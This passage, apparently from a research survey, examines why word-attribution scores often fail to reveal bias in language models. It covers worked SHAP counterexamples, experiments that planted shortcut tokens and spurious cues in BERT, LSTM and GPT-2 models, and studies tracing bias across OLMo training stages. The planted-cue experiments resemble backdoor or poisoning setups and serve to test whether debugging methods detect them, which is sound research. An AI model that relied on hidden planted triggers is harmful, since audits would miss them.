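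The theorem also describes the worst model in a class, and training may rarely produce such models. It therefore does not conflict with the correlations of up to 0.66 that Wang and colleagues found between attribution scores and individual unfairness in BERT.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, examine when a score is informative. They count an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model might be computing, given its output for one input. A gradient doesn't do this for differentiable functions in general, because a function can have any slope at one point and still do almost anything elsewhere. The gradient is informative if the developer already knows that the function has small slopes and bends little. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative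 for shallow ones. A developer who relies on a word score is therefore also assuming that the model is fairly simple, and the score can't confirm that assumption.

### A pronoun that scores zero

Counterexamples also exist for features with only two values, which are closer to the case of a word that is present or absent. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give one with two features and four possible inputs. Here is a version with words, in which the numbers are shifted so that they could be probabilities:

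| | Nurse | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| She is a … | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| He is a … | 0.9 | 0.1 |

For "She is a nurse", changing the pronoun moves the output from 0.7 to 0.9, while changing the occupation has no effect. To compute the SHAP scores, treat all four sentences as equally likely. The average output is 0.6. It is 0.7 for the two sentences with "she" and 0.8 for the two with "nurse", and the sentence with both words has an output of 0.7. The scores are:

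she = ½(0.7 − 0.6) + ½(0.7 − 0.8) = 0

nurse = ½(0.8 − 0.6) + ½(0.7 − 0.7) = 0.1

The pronoun gets a score of zero even though it is the only word whose replacement changes the output. "She" raises the average output when the occupation is unknown and lowers the output when the occupation is "nurse", and the two effects cancel.

Scoring more sentences helps in this case, because the pronoun's score is 0.2 in "She is a clerk" and −0.2 in "He is a clerk". But *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a function whose first feature scores zero on every input that occurs in the data, although the output clearly depends on it. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of features that never occur together in the data, and the outputs for those combinations can hide the feature's effect.

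They also prove that if a feature's SHAP score is zero for every combination of values the features can take, the function doesn't depend on that feature for any of those combinations. They recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores. Shuffling the words of ordinary sentences this way would produce nonsense, but a grammar that fills each slot independently, as Astraea's does in its random phase, produces such combinations without shuffling.

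### Redundant words and words that act together

Suppose a model sorts staff descriptions into pay bands. Its output for the low band is 0.9 if the text contains "she" or "nurse", and 0.1 otherwise. A second model reads notes about employees, and its output for "unreliable" is 0.9 only if the text contains both "she" and "late". The table shows the results for one sentence given to each model.

| | "She is a nurse" (either word is enough) | "She was late" (both words are needed) |
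|---|---|---|
| Output for the full sentence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Output without "she" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Output without the other word | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Output without both words | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Occlusion scores | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Shapley values | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Change when "he" replaces "she" | 0 | 0.8 |

In the first sentence, the two words together raise the output by 0.8, but occlusion misses both because removing either one leaves the output unchanged. It would miss redundant dialect features for the same reason. Shapley values credit both words. The word added first raises the output by 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.4. In the second sentence, the word added first contributes nothing and the other raises the output by 0.8, so each again averages 0.4. A developer therefore can't tell from the Shapley values whether either word is enough to raise the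 output or both are needed.

The swap test for "She was late" attributes the full 0.8 change in output to the identity word. This correctly answers the fairness question, but only because the tester chose to swap just the pronoun. Replacing "late" with "early" would also change the output by 0.8. A manager might accept that lateness affects the rating but object to gender affecting it, and that judgement about fairness can't be derived from any score.

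Redundancy can mislead a swap test too. The first model gives "She is a nurse" and "He is a nurse" the same score of 0.9, so that pair passes. The bias appears only in other sentences, such as "She is a clerk" at 0.9 and "He is a clerk" at 0.1. Real CVs often contain several signs of gender, such as a name, a pronoun and a women's college, so a tester should change them all together as well as one at a time.

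Scores for larger parts of a system have the same weakness. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a team of language-model agents in which each agent has an identical copy. Removing any one agent changes nothing, so its leave-one-out score is zero.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, treat a similar result as an advantage. They score each part of a prompt by the information it adds once the rest is known, so that repeating an instruction doesn't make it look more important. Two exact copies of an instruction then both score zero. This doesn't match their example, in which two people give the same directions to a café and the first should get most of the credit. It also contradicts their claim that adding redundant text leaves the other scores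 unchanged, since adding a copy reduces the original's score to zero.

Complete and linear methods can also disagree about words that act together. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. Its output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). Shapley values give each number ½. Integrated gradients give the first number the full 1, because it is the smaller number all along the straight path from the baseline to the input, so only it affects the output. The paper calls a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

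### Different training data, same model

The limits so far concern how a model uses its input. There is a simpler argument against using word scores to identify a training-side cause, meaning one in the data, tokenizer, architecture, training procedure or random seed.

Suppose two companies each train a toxicity classifier whose only input is whether a comment contains "she" or "he". Company A trains on 100 comments of each kind, and 30 of each are really toxic. Its labellers are prejudiced and mark 60 of the "she" comments as toxic, but they label the "he" comments correctly. Company B trains on 200 comments of each kind and labels them all correctly, but it collected them from unusual discussions in which 120 of the "she" comments and 60 of the "he" comments were toxic.

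A classifier trained to predict the labels as well as possible will output the share of toxic labels for each pronoun. For A, that is 60/100 = 0.6 for "she" and 30/100 = 0.3 for "he". For B, it is 120/200 = 0.6 and 60/200 = 0.3. The two classifiers compute the same function, so every counterfactual pair, violation rate and Shapley value is the same for both. In symbols, if D is any diagnosis that depends only on a model's outputs:

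f_A = f_B implies D(f_A) = D(f_B)

No such diagnosis can correctly identify the labels as the cause at company A and the choice of comments as the cause at company B. Yet correcting the labels would lower A's output for "she" to 0.3 but change nothing at B. A third company could get the same outputs from a handwritten rule, with no training data.

Gradient methods have the same problem, even though they look inside the network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues that two networks with the same output for every input should always receive the same attributions, and gradients and integrated gradients meet this requirement. So does SHAP, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass a score back through the network layer by layer, can give different results for two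 such networks. But those differences reflect how each network computes the function, and need not reveal what data it learned from. If A and B both use logistic regression, even their parameters are identical, with a starting value of −0.85 and a weight of 1.25 for "she".

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that two datasets can lead to exactly the same set of models if every training run on one has a counterpart on the other with the same parameters. Large networks trained on different data are unlikely to match this exactly. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites work showing that such exact copying is unrealistic in practice because small rounding errors grow during training. The argument holds without an exact match, because a tester gets the same results from two models that agree on every text the tester tries.

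Recovering a network's training data from its parameters is also difficult. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that search for data satisfying the mathematical conditions a fully trained network should meet. They proved that infinitely many other datasets can satisfy the same conditions, some of them arbitrarily far from the real one. For example, an attacker can often replace one training example with two, on opposite sides of it. An attacker therefore needs prior knowledge to pick out the real dataset, although the proof doesn't show that training on the others would produce the same network.

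### Same training data, different scores

Scores can also change when a model is retrained on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if two features are closely correlated, retraining with a new random seed can reverse their order of importance. If "she" and "nurse" always appeared together in the training texts, for instance, a network could learn to rely on either.

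The proof starts with two good models, one that relies more on "she" and one that relies more on "nurse". A ranking that is true to each model must change from one to the other, so it can be stable only if it ties the two words. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings of this kind. Averaging the scores of 25 or more models makes the rankings much more stable, but features that play the same role are then tied.

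Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination, where a model uses one feature as a stand-in for a protected one, are unreliable when features are correlated. That is fair if the auditor is drawing conclusions about the data or the next version of the model. Correlation matters less in an audit of a single deployed model, because SHAP's ranking of the features can be correct for that model even if another training run would reverse it.

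Developers can also train a model to look fair under attribution while its predictions stay biased, as research cited by Wang and colleagues has found.

### Questions that direct testing can answer

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what question needs answering and then querying the model about it. They argue that repeated queries of this kind can do better than more complex attribution methods.

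One counterfactual pair is enough to test a single swap, and the result is exact if the model always gives the same output for the same text. The test requires no baseline, reference inputs or assumption about how simple the model is. If a chatbot's answers vary, the test requires repeated runs and gives an estimate.

A tester can settle somewhat broader questions in the same way if the list of cases is short. Checking 43 occupations with two pronouns in one sentence template takes 86 runs and shows exactly which occupations violate the fairness condition in that template.

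When there are too many cases to test them all, a random sample can still give a probabilistic guarantee. If at least 5% of the pairs that a grammar can produce are violations, the chance that 59 random pairs include none is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Finding no violations in 59 pairs is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 5% for sentences from that grammar.

A test result for one pair of texts does not automatically extend to other texts. Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactual explanations, which show a changed input that gets a different decision, are as uninformative about differentiable functions in general as gradients are. A failed pair shows that the model treats those two texts differently, but the tester needs more pairs to learn how widely it does so.

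## Experiments in which researchers planted the fault

The impossibility theorem covers only the worst case. To learn how attribution scores perform on more typical models, researchers plant a known fault in a model and check whether the scores reveal it.

When researchers plant the fault themselves, they know the right answer and can compare an attribution method's results with it. The usual faithfulness test, which masks the highest-scoring words, has no known right answer, and a random choice of words can do well on it. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model was certain that a piece of code had a security flaw. Deleting the top fifth of the words, as ranked by either of two attribution methods, lowered the model's certainty to 28%, while deleting a random fifth lowered it to 12%.

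Many of the early experiments used images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared attributions from a trained network with those from an untrained network and from one trained on shuffled labels. Some widely used methods highlighted much the same parts of a picture for all three networks, as a program that traces outlines would.

### A planted background

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in the training data, the model's parameters and the inputs it receives after training. For one of the data faults, they trained a small network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then sorted pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them with 97% accuracy, which confirms that it had learned to use the background.

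For images, an attribution method produces a map by giving each pixel a score. The researchers compared each map with the one they expected, using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The maps from all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, so they appeared to show the planted background.

These high scores depend partly on how the researchers built the expected map. They started with a plain mask covering the background but not the animal, then weighted it by the attribution for the same background without an animal. If they computed that attribution with the method under test, this choice produced some of the similarity. Against the plain mask, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. One of those two, VarGrad, scored highest against the weighted mask, at 0.98. A low score against the plain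 mask doesn't prove that a method missed the background, because a map that highlights only a few bamboo stems also differs from a uniform mask. Still, the evidence is less consistent than the range of 0.78 to 0.98 suggests.

### Wrong labels and damaged weights

In another test, the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. They compared two maps of the same image, one from a network trained with the image's correct label and one from a network trained with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a developer looking at the maps would have little chance of spotting the bad label. This makes sense, because the fault was in the label and the image was unchanged.

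The network may also have failed to learn many of the wrong labels. Its accuracy on the training images was 93.2%. If that figure was measured against the flipped labels, the network's predictions could have differed from up to 68% of the wrong ones, and there would be little reason to expect the maps for those images to change.

Maps that look alike can also rank pixels very differently. To test inputs unlike the training data, Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. The plain-gradient maps had a visual similarity of 0.70 to maps from a network trained on clothing, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was only 0.001. The maps for correct and wrong labels could also look alike but differ in their pixel rankings.

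For the parameter fault, the researchers replaced the weights of VGG-16, a large image network, with random values, one layer at a time from the top down. Several methods, including Guided Backpropagation and some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, produced almost the same map after the upper layers were randomized. These methods change the rules for passing scores back through the network and add up mainly positive contributions. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that such calculations converge towards a rank-1 matrix, so the upper layers can make the map stronger or weaker but can hardly change its pattern.

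This result does not carry over directly to text. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomized the layers of a BERT sentiment classifier and found that its integrated gradients changed almost completely, with a median similarity to the original scores close to zero. On images, the same method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so the picture's outlines still appear in the scores after the network is randomized. On text, it adds up the scores for hundreds of embedding entries, which cancels out most of the fixed pattern that comes from the input values.

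The text experiment used integrated gradients, not Guided Backpropagation, so it does not show that the methods that failed on VGG-16 would work on BERT. A developer would also need the original scores to notice a change. Two common measures of attribution quality stayed good or improved as the researchers damaged BERT, so they would not have alerted a developer to the damage.

### Cues that nobody suspects

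In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew to look at the background. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when a developer doesn't know what to suspect. Their example is an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray.

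They planted three cues, each in the images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the model had put in some other class and counted how many moved to the class c that the cue had marked in training:

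spurious score = Pr(f(x with cue) = c, given f(x) ≠ c)

A model with a score above 0.85 counted as faulty, and one with scores below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal. The table gives the visual similarity of plain-gradient maps in the tests with the hospital tag.

| Maps compared | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, and the expected map | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
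| Faulty and normal models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Faulty and normal models on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the expected map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The first row shows that attribution could confirm a suspected tag moderately well, and the last row shows how often it might raise a false alarm. For dog breeds, the normal model's maps resembled the expected map of a faulty model more closely than the faulty model's own maps did. Guided Backpropagation confirmed the tag best, with scores from 0.76 to 0.88, but it also scored 0.61 to 0.81 on normal models. It seems to highlight a visible tag whether or not the model uses that tag.

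Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unsuspected tag. The second row only partly supports this, because a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the faulty model's maps did differ from the normal model's. But the engineer in the example has no normal model to compare with, and a map of an untagged image can't show the tag.

Every attribution method performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the cue. They also tried TCAV, which tests whether a network responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV confirmed the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than attribution, but it could not confirm the blur. It also tests only concepts that the user has already thought of.

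A developer who already suspects a cue can also skip attribution, add the cue and watch the predictions, as with a counterfactual pair.

### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran the corresponding experiment on text. They invented tokens that did not occur in their datasets and used them to plant three kinds of cue:

- **One token.** Its presence decides the label.
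- **A token in context.** It decides the label only if another special token is also present.
- **An ordered pair.** Two tokens decide the label by the order in which they appear.

Filippova and Ebert (2022) illustrate the ordered pair in a summary of the work, using the invented tokens "zeroa" and "onea". The review "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets a negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea". If the review contains only "zeroa" of the two, it keeps its positive label.

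The researchers added such examples to two sets of film reviews and to a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, making each dataset 20% larger. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence. On test texts where only the cue predicted the label, these models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained without the cue were right half the time. The models trained with the cue must therefore have relied on the planted tokens.

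The researchers scored each attribution method by its precision. For a one-token cue, precision is the share of texts in which that token ranks first. For a two-token cue, it is the average share of the top two places that the planted tokens fill, so a method that always finds only one of them scores 0.5. The results below are for the toxicity data, and those for integrated gradients use the best of three baselines on each network. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

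| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Input × gradient | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
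| LIME | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The ranking of methods almost reverses between the networks. On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient found nearly every planted token, but on the LSTM it was the worst method for finding a single token. When the cue was a single token, input × gradient always found it on the LSTM but usually missed it on BERT. Success with one token did not guarantee success with two. LIME scored perfectly on single tokens on both networks, but its precision fell to 0.59 on BERT when the cue depended on context.

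Small changes in settings also affected the results. On BERT, integrated gradients found 99% of the single tokens in long film reviews when the baseline was BERT's mask token, but only 28% when it was the padding token. Taking the mean of the gradient instead of its L2 norm made the results on BERT far worse, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues later found for biased predictions.

Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for BERT, but more generally they advise developers to guess what kind of cue a model may have learned, plant a similar cue in a copy of the model, and see which method finds it. Sarpong and Commey still endorse this protocol in 2026, because people's opinions about which words should matter can't establish which words a model uses. But each result comes from a single training run, so the random seed could explain some of the smaller differences.

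### A later test on GPT-2

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted more realistic cues in GPT-2, a generative model from 2019. They put one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, but inserting them into test reviews lowered GPT-2's accuracy. On positive reviews, accuracy fell from 84% with the original actors to 54% with the name from the negative training reviews. On negative reviews, it fell from 70% to 33% with the name from the positive ones.

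The researchers then compared the attribution scores of the planted names with those of random names in the same reviews. LIME and a new method that traces the prediction back through a few attention heads both separated the two groups better than integrated gradients did. The new method needed one run of the model per review, while LIME needed 3,000.

Switching off those heads cut the average drop in accuracy from 30 percentage points to 6, and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point. This is stronger evidence than a high score because it shows that most of the drop depended on those heads. However, accuracy on negative reviews still fell by 11 points when they contained the name from positive reviews.

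The comparison with random names also requires the tester to know which word to examine. It shows that a planted name tends to score higher than another name in its place, but it does not measure how often a developer who suspected nothing would notice the planted name.

### People as debuggers

Three of the research teams asked people to find the faults. In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 participants played the role of quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale.

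The normal model got median ratings of 3 or 4, depending on the attribution method. The model trained on wrong labels got 1 or 2, and participants also rejected the models that had re-initialised weights or were shown unfamiliar breeds. They mostly said they rejected these models because of the wrong predictions, not the maps. The model that relied on backgrounds got 2 or 3. Most participants noticed that its maps highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended it. It is easy to see that a model has mistaken a poodle for a beagle, so people might rely more on attributions in a less familiar task, as the researchers acknowledge.

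The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told one of two groups about possible false cues. In the uninformed group, the faulty model's median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw attribution maps. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The median rating with attribution maps was also 3 in the informed group. Only informed participants who used TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2.

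Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) got somewhat better results with text in a small study, *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. They planted adjectives, first names or gendered pronouns in film reviews. In the pronoun version, male pronouns appeared only in positive training reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones. Nine graduate students then looked at reviews the model had misclassified and tried to name the planted cue.

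With integrated gradients, the students identified the cue with 31.6% accuracy. When they saw only the training reviews that had most influenced the prediction, accuracy was 3.7%, and most students gave up early. Highlighting the important words in those reviews raised accuracy to 47.0%. The study is too small for precise comparisons, and Bastings and colleagues argue that the team's settings for its gradient methods work badly on BERT.

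The students could also type their own sentences into the model, and did so about 22 times per task when using integrated gradients. Attribution may therefore have mainly helped them decide what to test.

### From planted cues to social bias

These results apply most directly to a bias that depends on a single word. If a toxicity classifier treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity, the word acts much like a planted word, and a well-chosen attribution method should often rank it highly. But most of the planted words predicted the label perfectly, which real identity terms rarely do. Eshuijs and colleagues found that an actor's name still lowered accuracy by 4 points when it matched the label only 80% of the time and appeared in very few reviews. Their attribution tests used only names that always matched the label, so the tests don't show whether the methods would find a name that matched less often.

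A bias spread across a text, such as one against a dialect, may be closer to the blurred background. Pezeshkpour and colleagues describe a similar problem in models that predict whether one sentence follows from another. These models often predict that it does when the two sentences share most of their words. In test pairs where the first sentence contains every word of the second, highlighting words can't reveal this pattern because every word is part of it.

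In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wrote male, female and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences and trained BERT, a pre-trained model, to tell the versions apart. Only the gendered words differ, so the researchers counted any attribution to other words as an error. How much of the attribution went to the gendered words depended on the attribution method and on which of BERT's layers they had retrained. Retraining the embeddings brought the clearest gains.

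The researchers take this as a sign that gender bias from pre-training affects the scores. But if BERT had learned to associate "kitchen" with women, a high score for "kitchen" would describe the model correctly, even though the benchmark would mark it as wrong. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't easily tell whether such a score reflects a biased model or something else. Planted tokens avoid this problem because researchers can first prove that the model relies on them.

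The result on wrong labels needs the most careful reading. Adebayo and colleagues flipped labels without regard to the images' content, so nothing in the images predicted the errors. But if prejudiced labellers mark harmless comments as toxic more often when they contain "she", the errors follow a word, and a model can learn to rely on it as one did with the bamboo. Attribution might then highlight "she", but it would do the same if the labels were correct and the developers had collected a set in which "she" appeared unusually often in toxic comments.

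## Comparing trained models to find causes outside the input

A toxicity classifier can learn to penalize "she" from prejudiced labels or from an unrepresentative set of comments, and attribution scores may look the same in both cases. To tell such causes apart, researchers can compare models. They keep the test texts fixed, change one part of training, and see whether the bias changes with it:

effect of the change = bias of the new model − bias of the original model

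Two problems often complicate the comparison. A new training run usually has a new random seed, so the effect has to be larger than the differences that seeds ordinarily cause. The two models may also differ in more ways than the researchers intended. Many studies use OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes the training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training.

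### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether a model's biases come from pre-training or from instruction tuning, the first part of post-training, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good answers. They took two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, and tuned each on both Tulu-2, the collection OLMo's developers had used, and Flan, the collection Google had used for T5. They call this design cross-tuning.

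If the biases came mainly from the instruction data, OLMo tuned on Flan should resemble T5 tuned on Flan. If they came mainly from pre-training, OLMo should keep its own pattern of biases whichever instruction data it was tuned on. The researchers trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, producing 12 models. To save computing time, they used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

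They tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have documented in people. Each test compares a neutral question with a version that contains something irrelevant. In the test for anchoring, the neutral question asks a manager what share of some equipment to allocate to a new project. The other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. For most of the biases, the score in simplified form is:

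score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ is the answer to the neutral question and a₂ is the answer to the altered one. The factor k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model erred in the same direction as people do. If a model answers 50% without the anchor and 70% with it, its score is 20/70, or 0.29.

Most of these 32 biases are not fairness violations because they don't involve social groups, as with an anchor of 74%. The two that come close are stereotyping, where a person's group changes the judgement, and in-group bias, which favours members of one's own group. The table gives the scores for in-group bias and for belief bias, where the believability of a conclusion affects whether the model accepts a valid argument for it.

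| Pre-trained model | Instruction data | Belief bias, three seeds | In-group bias, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | 0.04, 0.35, 0.02 |
| OLMo | Flan | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 | 0.42, 0.11, 0.40 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 | −0.04, −0.08, 0.67 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.36, 0.39, 0.71 |

Belief bias varies with the pre-trained model. All six versions of OLMo have negative scores and all six versions of T5 have positive ones, whichever collection they were trained on. The example favours this pattern because the researchers chose belief bias after seeing that the original tuned models had opposite scores.

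In-group bias shows no such pattern. T5 tuned on Flan scored from −0.08 to 0.67 depending on the seed, a much wider range than that of the row averages, which run from 0.14 to 0.49. Stereotyping scores were close to zero in all but one of the 12 models, so there was little stereotyping to trace. The experiment therefore does not establish whether pre-training or instruction data matters more for these two biases, the ones most closely related to fairness.

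To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured how well the points formed groups. For a single model, the silhouette score is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here, a is the model's average distance from the other models in its own group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. A score of 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Grouping the models by pre-training gave an average score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups.

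The researchers conclude that biases originate primarily in pre-training. The comparison supports ranking pre-training first, but a silhouette score of 0.104 is low. Models with the same pre-training were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different pre-training were 1.33 apart, so the groups overlap considerably. When the researchers used 6,000 scores for individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, the instruction data also had a statistically significant effect, with a silhouette score of 0.034, compared with 0.066 for pre-training. Pre-training also mattered more in six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned without LoRA.

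In this experiment, "pre-training" covers all the differences between OLMo and T5 in training text, tokenizer, architecture and size, any of which could explain why their biases differ. Separating them would require pre-training several models that differ in only one respect, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes very small language models as a cheaper way to run such experiments.

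The three versions of T5 tuned on Flan with different seeds all scored 0.51 on MMLU, a common test of knowledge, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have thought them interchangeable. Yet on the same test questions, an input-space diagnosis would probably have flagged the words for the speaker's own group in the third version, which scored 0.67, and found nothing unusual in the other two.

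Averaging over seeds helps, but three seeds may be too few. The averages correlated with the original tuned models' scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, accounting for only about a quarter and a third of the variation, respectively. Itzhak and colleagues nevertheless describe the original patterns as largely preserved.

### Following one model through its training

Comparing the versions that developers save between stages of training takes less compute, because the researchers don't have to train anything. OLMo 3 has four such versions. The first is the pre-trained base model, and each later version adds a stage of training: instruction tuning, then preference tuning, which teaches the model from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

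*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compares stories about workers in 15 occupations, written by four versions of a language model from different stages of training. For half of the 19,200 stories, the prompt did not state the worker's gender, and another language model classified the gender each story assumed. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half of the base model's characters were women, the shares after these stages would be 70%, 73% and 76%.

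The first step is the largest, but it is also the hardest to interpret because part of it could come from a difference in prompts. A base model continues a text and does not reliably follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a first-person description to complete. They instructed the other three versions to write a story.

The three later versions received the same prompt, so comparing them is fairer, but the 95% confidence intervals for their odds ratios overlap a great deal (1.72 to 3.11 after instruction tuning and 2.14 to 4.62 after the last stage). The study is therefore only weak evidence that preference tuning added to the shift.

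Looking only at input words would have missed most of this. Carpenters and mechanics were much less likely to be women than artists were, and secretaries and nurses were much more likely. These stereotypes persisted through post-training, so a count like Astraea's could flag "carpenter" in every version of the model, but it could not detect the general rise in female characters across occupations.

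When the prompt stated the worker's gender, the base model's stories about women varied slightly more in content than its stories about men. In each later version, stories about men were more varied than the base model's, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. The increase for women was 0.27 standard deviations after instruction tuning and indistinguishable from zero after the other two stages, so stories about men now varied more than stories about women. Swapping "male" and "female" in the final version's prompts would reveal this new difference, but not that the base model lacked it.

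*Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared hiring decisions by versions of OLMo from different stages of training. Age bias increased significantly during instruction tuning and hardly changed during preference tuning or reinforcement learning. The weight given to candidates' qualifications also increased most during instruction tuning, so the model became better at the task and more biased at the same stage. The paper warns against inferring much from one model. Tracing the finished model's biased outputs to input words might identify a birth year or graduation date, but that would give the developer no reason to check the instruction data first.

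Preference tuning can still introduce bias in other models, especially through a reward model. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* found such bias with every architecture it tested. Tracing that bias to the input would have identified the identity words in the prompts, but the likely remedy is to change the preference data.

### Biases that survive rewording

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes biases that began in pre-training from those that did not. The researchers studied choice biases, where a model keeps giving one answer although many others would be acceptable. These are not fairness violations, but the researchers could measure them with 4,442 questions at every stage of OLMo 3's training.

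They asked each question 30 times directly, then worked it into 30 everyday scenarios. When asked for a random popular butterfly, the instruction-tuned model always chose the monarch, and it chose the monarch in 93% of the scenarios, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. When asked for a random number, it chose 42 in 73% of the direct questions but only 13% of the scenarios. A bias counts as present if one answer makes up more than 65% of the direct responses. It is "deep" if that share times the answer's share in the scenarios exceeds 0.40, and "shallow" otherwise.

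Deep biases affected 9.8% of the questions in the base model and 12.6% in the final one, while shallow biases rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. The instruction-tuned model's favourite answer matched the base model's in 62% of cases where the bias was deepest and 21% where it was shallowest. This agrees with the finding by Itzhak and colleagues that pre-training matters most, although here too the researchers had to prompt the base model in a different format.

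If social biases behave in the same way, input-space diagnosis would work less well for deep biases than for shallow ones. A shallow bias depends on the wording, so comparing many wordings could reveal which phrases go with it. A deep bias appears with nearly every wording, so few phrases would stand out. Deep biases also most often date from pre-training, and they were harder to remove. Further tuning for more varied answers lowered the share of questions with shallow biases by 10.3 percentage points, but the share with deep biases by only 4.5.

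### Counting words in the training data

Once a comparison points to the training data, the developer still has to find the texts responsible. Counting words is the simplest approach. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, searched Dolma, the pre-training data of the first OLMo model, for 220 occupations. They sampled 100,000 documents for each occupation and counted the male and female words in the same sentences as the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 appeared more often with female words.

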